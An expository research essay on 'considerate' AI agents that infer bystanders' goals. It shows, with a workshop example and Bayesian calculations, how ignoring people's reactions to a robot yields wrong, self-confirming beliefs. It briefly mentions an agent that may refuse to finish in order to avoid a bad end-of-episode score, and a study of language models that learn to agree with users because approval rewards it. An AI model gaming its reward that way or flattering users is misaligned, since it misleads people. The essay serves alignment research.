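# How a considerate agent's presence distorts what it learns about other people's goals

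## What a considerate agent does and why it infers goals

A considerate agent is a robot or program that considers how its actions affect other people's welfare and options when it decides what to do. To do this, it needs some idea of what those people want. They seldom say, so the agent usually has to infer their goals from their behavior. But people behave differently when a robot is near them, watches them or tries to help. Part of the behavior the agent sees is then a response to the agent itself, so it can misjudge their goals.

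Suppose a robot and a worker share a workshop, with an axe hanging at one end and a hammer at the other. The robot has its own job, which requires it to move around, pick up tools and put them down. The worker needs one of the two tools for her job, but the robot does not know which. She is a bystander, meaning a person who shares the space with the agent but is neither its user nor its overseer. If the robot parks in front of the axe or takes the hammer away, she may be unaffected or lose the whole morning, depending on which tool she needs.

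### Side effects on other people

Engineers often train such a robot by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. Whoever writes the reward leaves things out. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) repeats two stock examples. In one, from Stuart Russell, a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in its way. In the other, a robot breaks a vase that stood on its best path. In each case, the reward covered only the errand, so the damage did not reduce the robot's reward. AI safety researchers call such damage a negative side effect.

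Several earlier remedies measured side effects from the robot's own standpoint. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, for example, penalised a robot for making states of the world harder for the robot itself to reach. Alamdari and colleagues measure side effects from the standpoint of whoever else uses the place, and they quote Dario Amodei and his co-authors in support: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In the workshop, carrying the hammer to the far wall harms the worker only if she needs the hammer, and how easily the robot could fetch it back matters little.

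### The reward formula

The basic version assumes a world with two stages. First the agent acts alone, until it reaches a terminal state, such as having left the room. Then other people (or other machines) come in and get on with their own business. A value function $V$ gives, for each state of the room, the total reward that somebody can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Since the agent does not know exactly what the others value, it works with a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. Its reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$ is then

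$$
r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') =
\begin{cases}
\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\
\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The sum is the value that others can expect from the room as the agent leaves it. For the workshop, $\mathcal{V}$ needs only two members, one for a worker who wants the axe and one for a worker who wants the hammer. A robot that finishes its shift with the hammer in an awkward corner lowers the hammer-seeker's value but not the axe-seeker's. If $P(V)$ puts most of its weight on the axe, the penalty for this is very small, so the robot leaves the hammer there.

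Alamdari and colleagues call the two weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent pursues its own task without regard for anyone else; with $\alpha_1 = 0$, it ignores its own task reward. They tested settings between these extremes in Craft-World, a grid loosely modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. At $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent left with the key, so the second couldn't make its box. When $\alpha_2$ was above zero, the first agent put the key back on its way to the exit. At higher settings, it also brought extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the second agent would come in. This was more help than the second agent needed, because it could have fetched the materials itself with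 no more effort. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle setting.

Because an agent is scored on consideration only at the end, it may prefer never to finish if it expects a bad score for what it leaves behind. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step carries a negative reward and the agent has a reliable way to finish, but it remains a risk outside those conditions.

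They also offer two replacements for the sum at the end of the formula. The worst-case variant uses

$$\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s'),$$

the value of the final state to whoever comes off worst in it. Probabilities drop out, apart from whether they are zero. A robot with this reward guards against the unlucky case however strongly the worker's movements point the other way, so a mistaken estimate of her goal does damage only if it rules the true goal out altogether. The price is that a remote possibility can dictate what the robot does. The variant that penalises only losses uses

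$$\sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}} P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\bigr),$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state. Making others worse off than they were at the start lowers the agent's reward, and making them better off earns it nothing. It could still do some harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

A small example shows how the three formulas differ. Several agents enter the grid at different points, and all want to play with the same doll. The first agent has to leave the doll somewhere after playing with it. Under the expected-value formula, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. Under the worst-case formula, it puts the doll where the agent with the longest walk has as short a walk as possible. Under the formula that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

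Measuring losses against the initial state works well only if nobody but the agent changes anything. In a busy workshop, this baseline would penalize the robot for the worker's own mess. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a later considerate agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment. Its penalty depends on the difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value of taking an action in a state and $\varnothing$ stands for inaction, and only negative differences count. This is still an odd baseline for a bystander, because a robot that does nothing remains present. If it is already standing in front of the axe, it receives no penalty for staying there.

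The agent can also weigh people differently, with a separate caring coefficient for each. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, retell an example from the earlier paper. The AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 for every step they take. The shortest path runs through Alice's garden, and she loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for Alice walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it takes a loss of 50 to build a fence, and Bob then has to take the long way too. The example assumes that the agent knows how Alice feels about her flowers. The 2024 paper also has a variant, option preservation, that rewards the agent for leaving other people able to start the tasks they might have. If all tasks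 are given equal probability, this variant needs no inference about goals.

### When the others are in the room

In the two-stage world, the worker never meets the robot. She finds the room as the robot left it, and the robot does not see what she does next. Alamdari and colleagues concede that the real world seldom works this way, though a household robot that operates while the residents are out comes close. So they add a version in which everyone acts at the same time. Their motivating example is an agent that takes a tool from the toolshed and keeps it for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so anyone else who needs the tool has to wait until the shift ends. A considerate agent should weigh the convenience of keeping the tool against the effort of returning it.

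For this case the agent works with possible reward functions for the others in place of value functions, and it receives a share of their expected reward at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

where $r_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th candidate for person $i$'s reward function and $P(r_{ij})$ the probability that it is the right one. They ran this in Craft-World too, with both agents starting in the same corner and again only one key. The first agent's behaviour fell into three patterns, depending on its caring coefficient for the second.

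| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between about 0.011 and 1 | uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile as soon as the coefficient exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that values the other's reward above its own.

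This rests on two assumptions. One is that the others follow fixed policies, or rules that determine what to do in each state. Alamdari and colleagues need this so that the problem stays Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If a second agent kept learning, the same action in the same state could lead to different results over time. In the key experiment, the second agent collects whatever it still lacks, in the order key, hammer, wood, and makes its box once it has all three. If only the key is missing, it goes to the place where the key should turn up and waits. A fixed policy can therefore respond to the state of the room, but these instructions take account of the first agent only through the key. The second agent never hurries because the first is waiting, and it never goes for the hammer first because the first agent is standing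 near the key. In the 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues keep the assumption, treating the others as part of the environment without explicitly modeling human actions.

The other assumption is that somebody supplies the probabilities. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have not tried to explain how to acquire a realistic distribution over value or reward functions. They suppose it could come from watching the environment, growing familiar with it over time, simulation or crowdsourcing. They warn that an agent with the wrong distribution may seem to protect people's wellbeing when it does not.

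### Inferring goals from behaviour

One shortcut that Alamdari and colleagues mention is Bart Bussmann and colleagues' empathic Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the reward it would get in the other's place. This works to the extent that the two want the same things. A robot that needs the hammer all day would wrongly conclude that the worker does too if the worker needs it only briefly. Goal inference, which estimates what someone wants from what the agent sees them do, is the more general way to fill in $P(V)$. Each candidate goal has its own value function, which is assigned the probability of that goal.

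The usual machinery is Bayes' rule. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a version for a person walking towards one of several places. Write $h_k$ for the person's position at step $k$ and $g$ for a possible goal. After each step the robot updates its belief:

$$P(g \mid h_{0:k+1}) \;\propto\; P(h_{k+1} \mid g, h_k)\; P(g \mid h_{0:k})$$

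The last term is what the robot believed before the step. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with goal $g$ would take this step. If someone who wants the hammer is more likely to step towards it than someone who wants the axe, seeing that step raises the probability that the hammer is the goal.

To compute the likelihood the robot needs a model of how goals turn into steps. People do not walk in perfect lines, so a model in which everyone always takes the best step would break down at the first wobble. Liu and colleagues follow common practice and treat the person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

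$$P(h_{k+1} \mid g, h_k) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\beta\, V_g(h_{k+1})\bigr)$$

In this set-up, $V_g$ combines a reward for reaching $g$, which shrinks with the remaining distance, and a penalty that accumulates during the walk. The number $\beta$ measures how rational the modelled person is. At $\beta = 0$, every step is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing from watching the person. When $\beta$ is large, the modelled person almost always takes the best step, so the robot draws strong conclusions from small movements. A slight detour away from the axe can then lead it to conclude that the worker does not want the axe.

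Inferring a person's goal is useful even when the inference is often wrong. Liu and colleagues had 196 people work online with a simulated robot to complete sets of five or six tasks as fast as possible. One robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became unworkable, one replanned whenever the person reached a target, and one predicted the target while the person was still on the way. The predicting robot was given the target for half of the participants and had to infer it from the person's motion for the other half. When it had to infer the target, it was wrong about 27% of the time, but teams still finished 0.47 seconds sooner than with the robot that waited for people to arrive. When it was given the target, the gain was 0.69 seconds. Participants preferred the predicting robot in both cases.

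The experiment's conditions were forgiving, though. The robot and participant shared an objective, and the robot could replan as soon as it noticed a mistake, so a false belief usually caused only a brief delay. A bystander doesn't share an objective with the robot. Participants also chose only the target, by clicking on it, and the program moved their figure there along a preset curve. The robot could therefore affect which target they picked but not the path their figure took. In a real workshop, a robot in the way changes the worker's path.

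### Keyhole and intended recognition

The likelihood above includes the person's position and goal but not the robot. Researchers in plan recognition, which infers people's goals and the steps by which they mean to reach them, call this situation keyhole recognition. They trace the term to *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982), a chapter about systems that work out a user's unstated goals in order to give more helpful answers. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) summarises how it differs from intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the recogniser watches someone go about their normal business, such as crossing a workshop to fetch a hammer, as if through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the person cooperates and acts so that the recogniser will understand, as when someone types a question into an information system.

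Later definitions loosen the keyhole case a little. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) also includes people who know that someone is watching but do not care, and adds a separate case, obstructed recognition, for people who deliberately get in the recogniser's way. Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?* that the modeller chooses whether the observed person is aware of the observer. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of plan-recognition methods at the time were designed for the keyhole case. Recent papers still make the keyhole assumption. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) infer where pedestrians and vehicles are heading from partial tracks, and explicitly assume that the observed party's actions are independent of the observer's presence and that the observer does nothing to influence that party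 or the surroundings. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) says the assumption holds for a high-altitude drone watching targets on the ground, but acknowledges that it limits other real-world uses and leaves relaxing it to future work.

Goldman and colleagues wanted software that would watch an operator handle an industrial emergency and take over some of the steps, but they knew of no plan-recognition system that dealt properly with the recogniser's own actions. They therefore treat a step by the machine as an intervention, which changes the situation but is no evidence about the person. In their example, an operator does something that fits two plans, and each plan gets a probability of about 0.67 (she may be pursuing both). If she then takes a step that only the first plan requires, the first becomes certain and the second falls to 0.33. If the machine takes that step for her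 instead, the first plan stays at 0.67. Likewise, a robot that brings the hammer to the bench should not take its presence there as evidence that the worker wanted it. The model accounts for how the machine's step changes what is left for the operator to do, but not for the operator doing the rest differently because a machine has joined in.

A visible considerate agent breaks both of the conditions that Anschel and Keren state. The worker can see the robot and may walk around it, wait for it to move or settle for the tool it is not blocking, so her actions are no longer independent of its presence. The robot also acts on what it infers. If it thinks she wants the hammer, it clears the way to the hammer, which changes the choice it is about to use as evidence. The intended case does not fit either, because she is not trying to tell the robot anything. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models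 of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the same gap in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's whole reward function from behaviour. The standard methods assume a passive observer and a person acting in isolation, but people who know that a robot is learning from them act differently. Even if the worker does not know or care that the robot is learning, she may act differently because it is standing between her and the axe.

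## How a reaction to the agent becomes a wrong belief about goals

The likelihood used so far for goal inference leaves out the robot, but the worker acts with the robot in the room. Her baseline behaviour is what she would do, given her goal, if the robot were absent. Her reaction is the difference between that and what she does when the robot is present, watching or helping. A robot that treats everything it sees as baseline behaviour will attribute part of her reaction to her goal.

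### The term missing from the likelihood

The worker's action $a$ comes from a distribution $P(a \mid g, x)$, where $g$ is her goal and $x$ is whatever the robot contributes to the situation: where it stands, what it is holding, what it has just done. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) uses similar notation for robots that meet the same person repeatedly. There, the person's policy depends on the robot's past actions and the person's own parameters, and a separate symbol stands for the person's baseline policy. In that paper, a robot is influential only if the change in the person's behaviour goes with a higher reward for the robot. That condition is irrelevant to goal inference, because a robot that blocks the axe by accident distorts the evidence as much as one that gains from blocking it.

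The correct update is

$$P(g \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g, x)\,P(g)$$

With $x_0$ standing for the robot's absence, a robot that leaves itself out of the model computes

$$\tilde P(g \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g, x_0)\,P(g)$$

The stationarity assumption is that people behave the same whether or not the agent is present or helping. We call a robot naive if it makes this assumption.

The robot knows $x$, because it knows where it is standing and what it has done. Its own action gives it no new evidence about her goal, since it chose that action using only what it had already seen. So the bias would disappear if the robot could condition on $x$, but it can't because it lacks a reaction model, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on both her goal and the robot's presence and actions.

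With only two goals, the size of the error is easy to write down. The correct odds on the axe are the naive odds multiplied by

$$C(a,x) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{axe}, x)\,/\,P(a \mid \text{axe}, x_0)}{P(a \mid \text{hammer}, x)\,/\,P(a \mid \text{hammer}, x_0)}$$

If the robot's presence makes an action half as likely for both kinds of worker, $C$ is 1 and the naive robot is right by luck. However strong or mild a reaction is, it misleads the robot only if it depends on the worker's goal. It usually will, since a robot at the axe end, for example, is mostly in the way of people who want the axe.

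### The workshop in numbers

Suppose the worker moves several times during the morning, each time to one end of the workshop or the other. She wants the same tool throughout, and each move depends only on her goal and on the robot. She doesn't always head for that tool, since she also needs nails and has colleagues to talk to. The probabilities below are hypothetical.

| Probability that she goes to the axe end | She wants the axe | She wants the hammer |
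|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Robot at the axe end | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The robot is standing at the axe end and starts from even odds on whether she wants the axe or the hammer. It then sees her go to the hammer end. Under the baseline model, an axe-seeker does this with probability 0.2 and a hammer-seeker with probability 0.8, so the naive robot's belief that she wants the axe falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20. Under the correct model, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, and the belief falls only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40. Many people who want the axe go to the other end when a robot is next to it, so her move is weak evidence that she wants the hammer.

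Suppose that she does want the axe, and that 4 of her first 10 moves are to the axe end, the share to expect from an axe-seeker with the robot in her way. For the naive robot, each move to the axe end multiplies the odds on the axe by 4 and each move to the hammer end divides them by 4. The odds end up at $4^4 \times (1/4)^6 = 1/16$, a probability of about 0.06, so the naive robot is nearly sure that she wants the hammer. With the correct model, a move to the axe end still multiplies the odds by 4, but a move to the hammer end multiplies them by only 2/3. The same ten moves then give odds of $4^4 \times (2/3)^6 \approx 22.5$, a probability of about 0.96 that she wants the axe.

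More observation makes this worse. The expected change in the log-odds on the axe from one more move by an axe-seeker is

$$\Delta = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{axe}, x)\,\ln\frac{L(a \mid \text{axe})}{L(a \mid \text{hammer})}$$

where $L$ is whichever likelihood the robot uses. The actual behaviour sets the weights in this sum, and the robot's model sets the logarithms. For the correct model, $\Delta = 0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx +0.31$. For the baseline model, $\Delta = 0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx -0.28$. Because the sign is negative, the naive robot grows surer of the wrong goal the longer it watches. After 50 typical moves it puts the odds on the axe at about one in a million.

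If an axe-seeker goes to the axe end with probability $p$ when the robot is there, the naive robot's expected change is $(2p-1)\ln 4$. This is positive at $p = 0.6$, so the robot still reaches the right answer, but more slowly. Below $p = 0.5$ the change is negative, and the robot moves towards the wrong answer. This happens because the robot considers only two kinds of worker, one who goes to the axe end 80% of the time and one who goes 20% of the time, and a worker who goes 40% of the time is closer to the second.

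A person's reaction to the robot hurts its inference much less than the robot's failure to account for that reaction. An axe-seeker alone in the workshop would shift the log-odds by 0.83 per move. A robot that stands in her way but has the correct model still gains 0.31 per move, a little over a third as much. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern for simulated people with built-in biases. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes hurt its inference and sometimes helped. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than any difference between biases did.

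How wrong can a model of people be before the inferred goal is badly off? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, when actions are continuous, a person's true behaviour can be as close as one likes to the assumed behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, and they consider this unlikely in practice. The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person turn away from it. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and assumed behaviour, where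 $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution fits another.)

That helps a robot whose model is nearly right, but a robot whose presence halves the worker's visits to one end of the room doesn't have such a model. Hong and colleagues also work through in detail only two biases: short-sightedness and a false idea of how the world responds to one's actions. Both belong to the person and stay the same whatever the learner does. A reaction changes whenever the robot moves, so a model that fits well while the robot is in the far corner can fit badly a minute later.

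### Overstated, reversed and destroyed evidence

In its mildest form, the error only overstates the evidence, as it does after a single move to the hammer end. The move favours the hammer by odds of 3 to 2, but the naive robot takes it as 4 to 1. If the worker really wants the hammer, the naive robot reaches the right conclusion too fast. Each move shifts its log-odds towards the hammer by 1.11 on average, when the evidence justifies 0.23. This overconfidence can do harm even when the conclusion is true, because a considerate agent weighs harms by their probability. A robot that is too sure of the hammer takes too little care of someone who might have wanted the axe.

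A robot that ignores a person's reaction to it can also give evidence too little weight. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take either, but a person who knows that the robot is learning always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. So if a person who is teaching takes the pavement, the grass is not allowed. A robot that starts from even odds and ignores her teaching still gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed. Conversely, if she was just walking and the robot assumes that she was teaching, it rules out the grass, even though she would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed.

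After ten moves, the naive robot's evidence was reversed, although it had read the direction of every move correctly. It gave each move to the axe end the right weight, because the robot's presence halves the probability of that move for both kinds of worker. But it overstated each move to the hammer end by a factor of 8/3. Over six such moves, the error multiplies to about 360, which turns odds of 22 to 1 on the axe into 16 to 1 against it.

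*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a closely related problem, in which the robot is wrong about what options the person had. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive, flashily packaged peanuts and buys those. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheap ones concludes that she likes flashy packaging. Similarly, a robot parked in front of the axe has taken away one of the worker's options, but if it is naive, it still counts that option as one she turned down.

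They simulated this in small grid worlds with randomly drawn sets of options, using 24 pairs of sets for each kind of mistake. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. When the robot assumed the person had all her real options plus a better one that she did not have, mean regret was 0.228. When it also overlooked some of her real options, mean regret was 2.059. The median was zero for every kind of mistake, so the high mean comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst almost 25. In those cases, the person had only bad options and chose the least bad, which was also the worst of all the options the robot considered. The robot therefore concluded that she wanted what she was trying to avoid. A robot with a two-ended picture of the workshop is in a similar position when a worker borrows an axe next door or waits outside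 until the robot leaves.

In the last case, the robot's action destroys the evidence. If the robot takes the axe away, or blocks it completely, people who want the axe and people who want the hammer may all go to the hammer end. The two goals then produce the same behaviour, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1, and even a robot with a perfect reaction model learns nothing from watching. The naive robot still divides the odds on the axe by 4 at every move. A better model can correct overstated or reversed evidence, because the worker's behaviour still depends on the goal, but here the robot has to change the situation first. For example, it could plan actions that lead people to states where their goals show more clearly, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026).

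### How the wrong belief closes the loop

So far, the robot has only watched. Suppose it now acts on its belief. It uses the axe for a few minutes at a time, and after each spell it can hang the axe back on the wall or keep it. The time and effort of hanging it up reduce the robot's welfare by 1.5. A worker who wants the axe and cannot get it loses 10 in welfare. A robot that weighs her welfare equally with its own returns the axe only if $10 \times P(\text{axe}) > 1.5$, that is, only if it believes the probability that she wants the axe is above 0.15.

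Suppose her first two moves are both to the hammer end. The naive robot's belief is now 1/17, or about 0.06. It expects her to lose 0.6 on average if it keeps the axe, so it keeps the axe. A robot with the correct model has a belief of 4/13, or about 0.31, expects an average loss of 3.1, and hangs the axe up. Both robots care about the worker equally and apply the same rule.

Once the robot has kept the axe, the worker can no longer fetch it. Suppose that she then works from the hammer end, whatever she wants. Her moves were weak evidence about her goal, but now that the robot has kept the axe, they are no evidence at all. The naive robot still treats them as strong confirmation. Its belief falls to about 0.015 after the third move and to 0.001 after the fifth, so it has less and less reason to give the axe back. This is a self-confirming belief, a wrong belief that leads the agent to act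 in a way that makes its later observations agree with the belief.

With the robot in her way, an axe-seeker makes her first two moves to the hammer end with probability 0.36, compared with 0.04 when she has the workshop to herself. Even if she starts differently, the naive robot stops returning the axe once her moves to the hammer end outnumber her moves to the axe end by two. Since she goes to the hammer end 60% of the time, this eventually happens with probability 1. If she did not react to the robot, the probability that it would ever happen would be 1/16.

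Higher stakes delay the outcome but don't change it. The key experiment by Alamdari and colleagues sets a cost of 1 against a benefit of 90, so a robot that is unsure whether the other agent wants the key should return it whenever the probability is above 1/90. With the workshop's likelihoods, the naive robot's probability falls below 1/90 once the hammer end leads by four moves instead of two, and a four-move lead also occurs with probability 1.

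The opposite error is much less dangerous because it produces the evidence that corrects it. A robot that wrongly believes the worker wants the axe hangs it up, at a loss of 1.5, and then watches her go to the hammer end nine times out of ten with both tools on the wall. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) draw the same contrast for economic policy. A policymaker with false beliefs may try a mistaken new policy, but the results then show that the beliefs were wrong. If a false belief keeps the policymaker from trying something, it can last forever, because what the policymaker does instead never produces data against it. Likewise, a considerate agent's mistake lasts when it leads the agent to wrongly withhold help.

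### Learning from data that one's own actions produce

Economists have studied such traps. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. Since nobody does, no player sees evidence against the wrong beliefs.

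Even a robot with the correct reaction model can end up in such a state. If an axe-seeker makes her first five moves to the hammer end (probability about 0.08), the robot's belief falls to 0.12 and it keeps the axe. From then on it learns nothing, and knows this, so its belief stays at 0.12. Its reasoning is sound, but the early evidence was misleading and more evidence now costs 1.5 per spell.

The naive robot has a further problem, because neither of its two hypotheses is true. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the general theory for agents of this kind, whose model does not contain the real world as one of its possibilities. For each hypothesis, they measure how badly it fits the data that the agent's own behaviour produces. In the workshop, with a robot that always takes action $x$, the measure is

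$$K(x, g) = \sum_a Q(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(a \mid x)}{L(a \mid g)}$$

where $Q(a \mid x)$ is how the worker really behaves when the robot does $x$, and $L(a \mid g)$ is how a worker with goal $g$ behaves according to the robot's model. (A correct model lets $L$ vary with $x$ as well.) This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. It is zero for a perfect fit. When an agent mixes several actions, each counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

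Esponda and Pouzo show why this is the right measure for an agent that uses Bayes' rule. With two hypotheses, the log-odds after $t$ observations are roughly $t$ times the difference between their divergences, in favour of the smaller one. The agent therefore ends up certain of whichever hypothesis fits less badly, even if both fit badly. For a worker who really wants the axe, the workshop gives these values:

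| Robot's model | What the robot does | Misfit of "she wants the axe" | Misfit of "she wants the hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | hangs the axe up | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Baseline | keeps the axe | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Correct | hangs the axe up | 0 | 0.31 |
| Correct | keeps the axe | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the first row, 0.28, is the naive robot's drift towards the wrong goal.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent behaves optimally given its belief, and its belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that fit best when it behaves that way. For the naive robot, the hammer fits better whatever it does, and a robot that is sure of the hammer keeps the axe, so keeping the axe is the only equilibrium. For the robot with the correct model, hanging the axe up is an equilibrium, because the axe is then the only hypothesis that fits. Keeping the axe is also an equilibrium, because both goals then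 fit perfectly and the robot can hold any belief, including one below 0.15. This second equilibrium is self-confirming, consistent with Esponda and Pouzo's proof that every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming when the agent's model includes the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem is that if an agent keeps updating by Bayes' rule, does what looks best at each moment and eventually settles into steady behavior, that behavior is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. (The proof adds small random variations to the payoffs.) The theory fits a considerate robot if we drop their usual assumption that agents observe their own payoffs, a case they leave to an appendix. The workshop robot's payoff includes the worker's loss of 10, but the robot never sees that loss. If it saw the loss even once, it would know which tool she wants.

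The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and has a wrong idea of how demand responds to price. Whenever it sticks to one price, the sales it sees make the other price look better. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36, still with a wrong belief about demand. The robot in the workshop could also fail to settle if the worker reacted differently. Suppose that when the robot keeps the axe, a worker who wants it goes to the axe end on 70% of her moves to get it back. The naive robot then decides that she wants the axe and hangs it up. She goes back to avoiding the robot, so it decides that she wants the hammer and keeps the axe again. Whether a naive robot gets stuck or goes back and forth depends on how people react when it fails to help them.

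*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes the same effect in people with wrong ideas about cause and effect. When their own choices generate the data, a wrong model can produce beliefs that justify those choices, even if better ones exist. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the theory to language models. In their account, a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong gets approval, and because it cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, the feedback seems to justify agreeing. This has the same structure as the workshop example, with the user's approval in place of the worker's moves. They use a looser concept than equilibrium to include behaviour that cycles, and they report that experiments on six families of language models match their predictions. The mathematics assumes a learner whose beliefs converge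 on the best-fitting hypotheses, and how closely language models resemble such a learner is an open question.

### What breaks the loop

According to Fudenberg and Levine, an agent must experiment enough with the actions it has been avoiding to get out of a self-confirming equilibrium. That works for the robot with the correct model. If it occasionally hangs the axe up despite its belief, an axe-seeker will sometimes come for the axe. Each move she makes while the axe is on the wall raises the robot's log-odds on the axe by 0.31 on average, so its belief eventually rises above 0.15 and stays there.

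It does not work for the naive robot. In the first row of the table, the robot hangs the axe up every time, and the hammer still fits better. Esponda and Pouzo stress that with a wrong model, beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting. Their example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent, and the instructor's words have no effect on them. A bad performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one, because both were unusual. An instructor who doesn't know about this regression to the mean concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and so criticises too much. The instructor keeps trying both actions, and the results of both support the error.

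The naive robot needs a different experiment, one in which its model is true. If it hangs up the axe and leaves, the worker returns to her baseline behaviour, and the naive likelihood is correct for as long as the robot can still see her, say through a camera. It need not be away all the time, or even know which observations to trust. Let $f$ be the share of moves that she makes with the robot gone. If it treats all moves alike, its expected change per move for an axe-seeker is

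$$\bigl(0.6 f - 0.2(1-f)\bigr)\ln 4$$

which is positive when $f$ is above one quarter. If the robot holds on to the axe whenever it is present, $f$ has to be above five eighths, because every move in its presence then goes to the hammer end. Both figures assume that she forgets the robot as soon as it leaves. That the outcome depends on a share fits a general result by Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, who show that the key to predicting what such an agent does in the long run is how often it has taken each action in the past.

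The robot could also check whether its model fits at all. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't reveal when both are bad. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who revise their whole view of cause and effect when they see something that none of their models can explain. Even so, an agent can remain in "perpetual delusion" if the evidence from its actions matches its false beliefs. Freedman and colleagues likewise suggest that a robot fall back on a safe policy when a person does something the robot believed impossible. A robot with a Boltzmann-rational model never triggers this fallback, because the model gives every action some probability.

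With enough observations, a statistical test can still detect that the robot's model doesn't fit her behaviour. A hammer-seeker who goes to the axe end 20% of the time would make at least four of ten moves there about one time in eight, so four out of ten would not be surprising. Forty out of a hundred would be five standard deviations too many. After the robot has kept the axe, the misfit shows up as too few moves to the axe end. A hammer-seeker on her baseline behaviour would have only about a 1% chance of staying away for 20 moves in a row. In both cases, the robot learns that its model is wrong but not which tool she wants.

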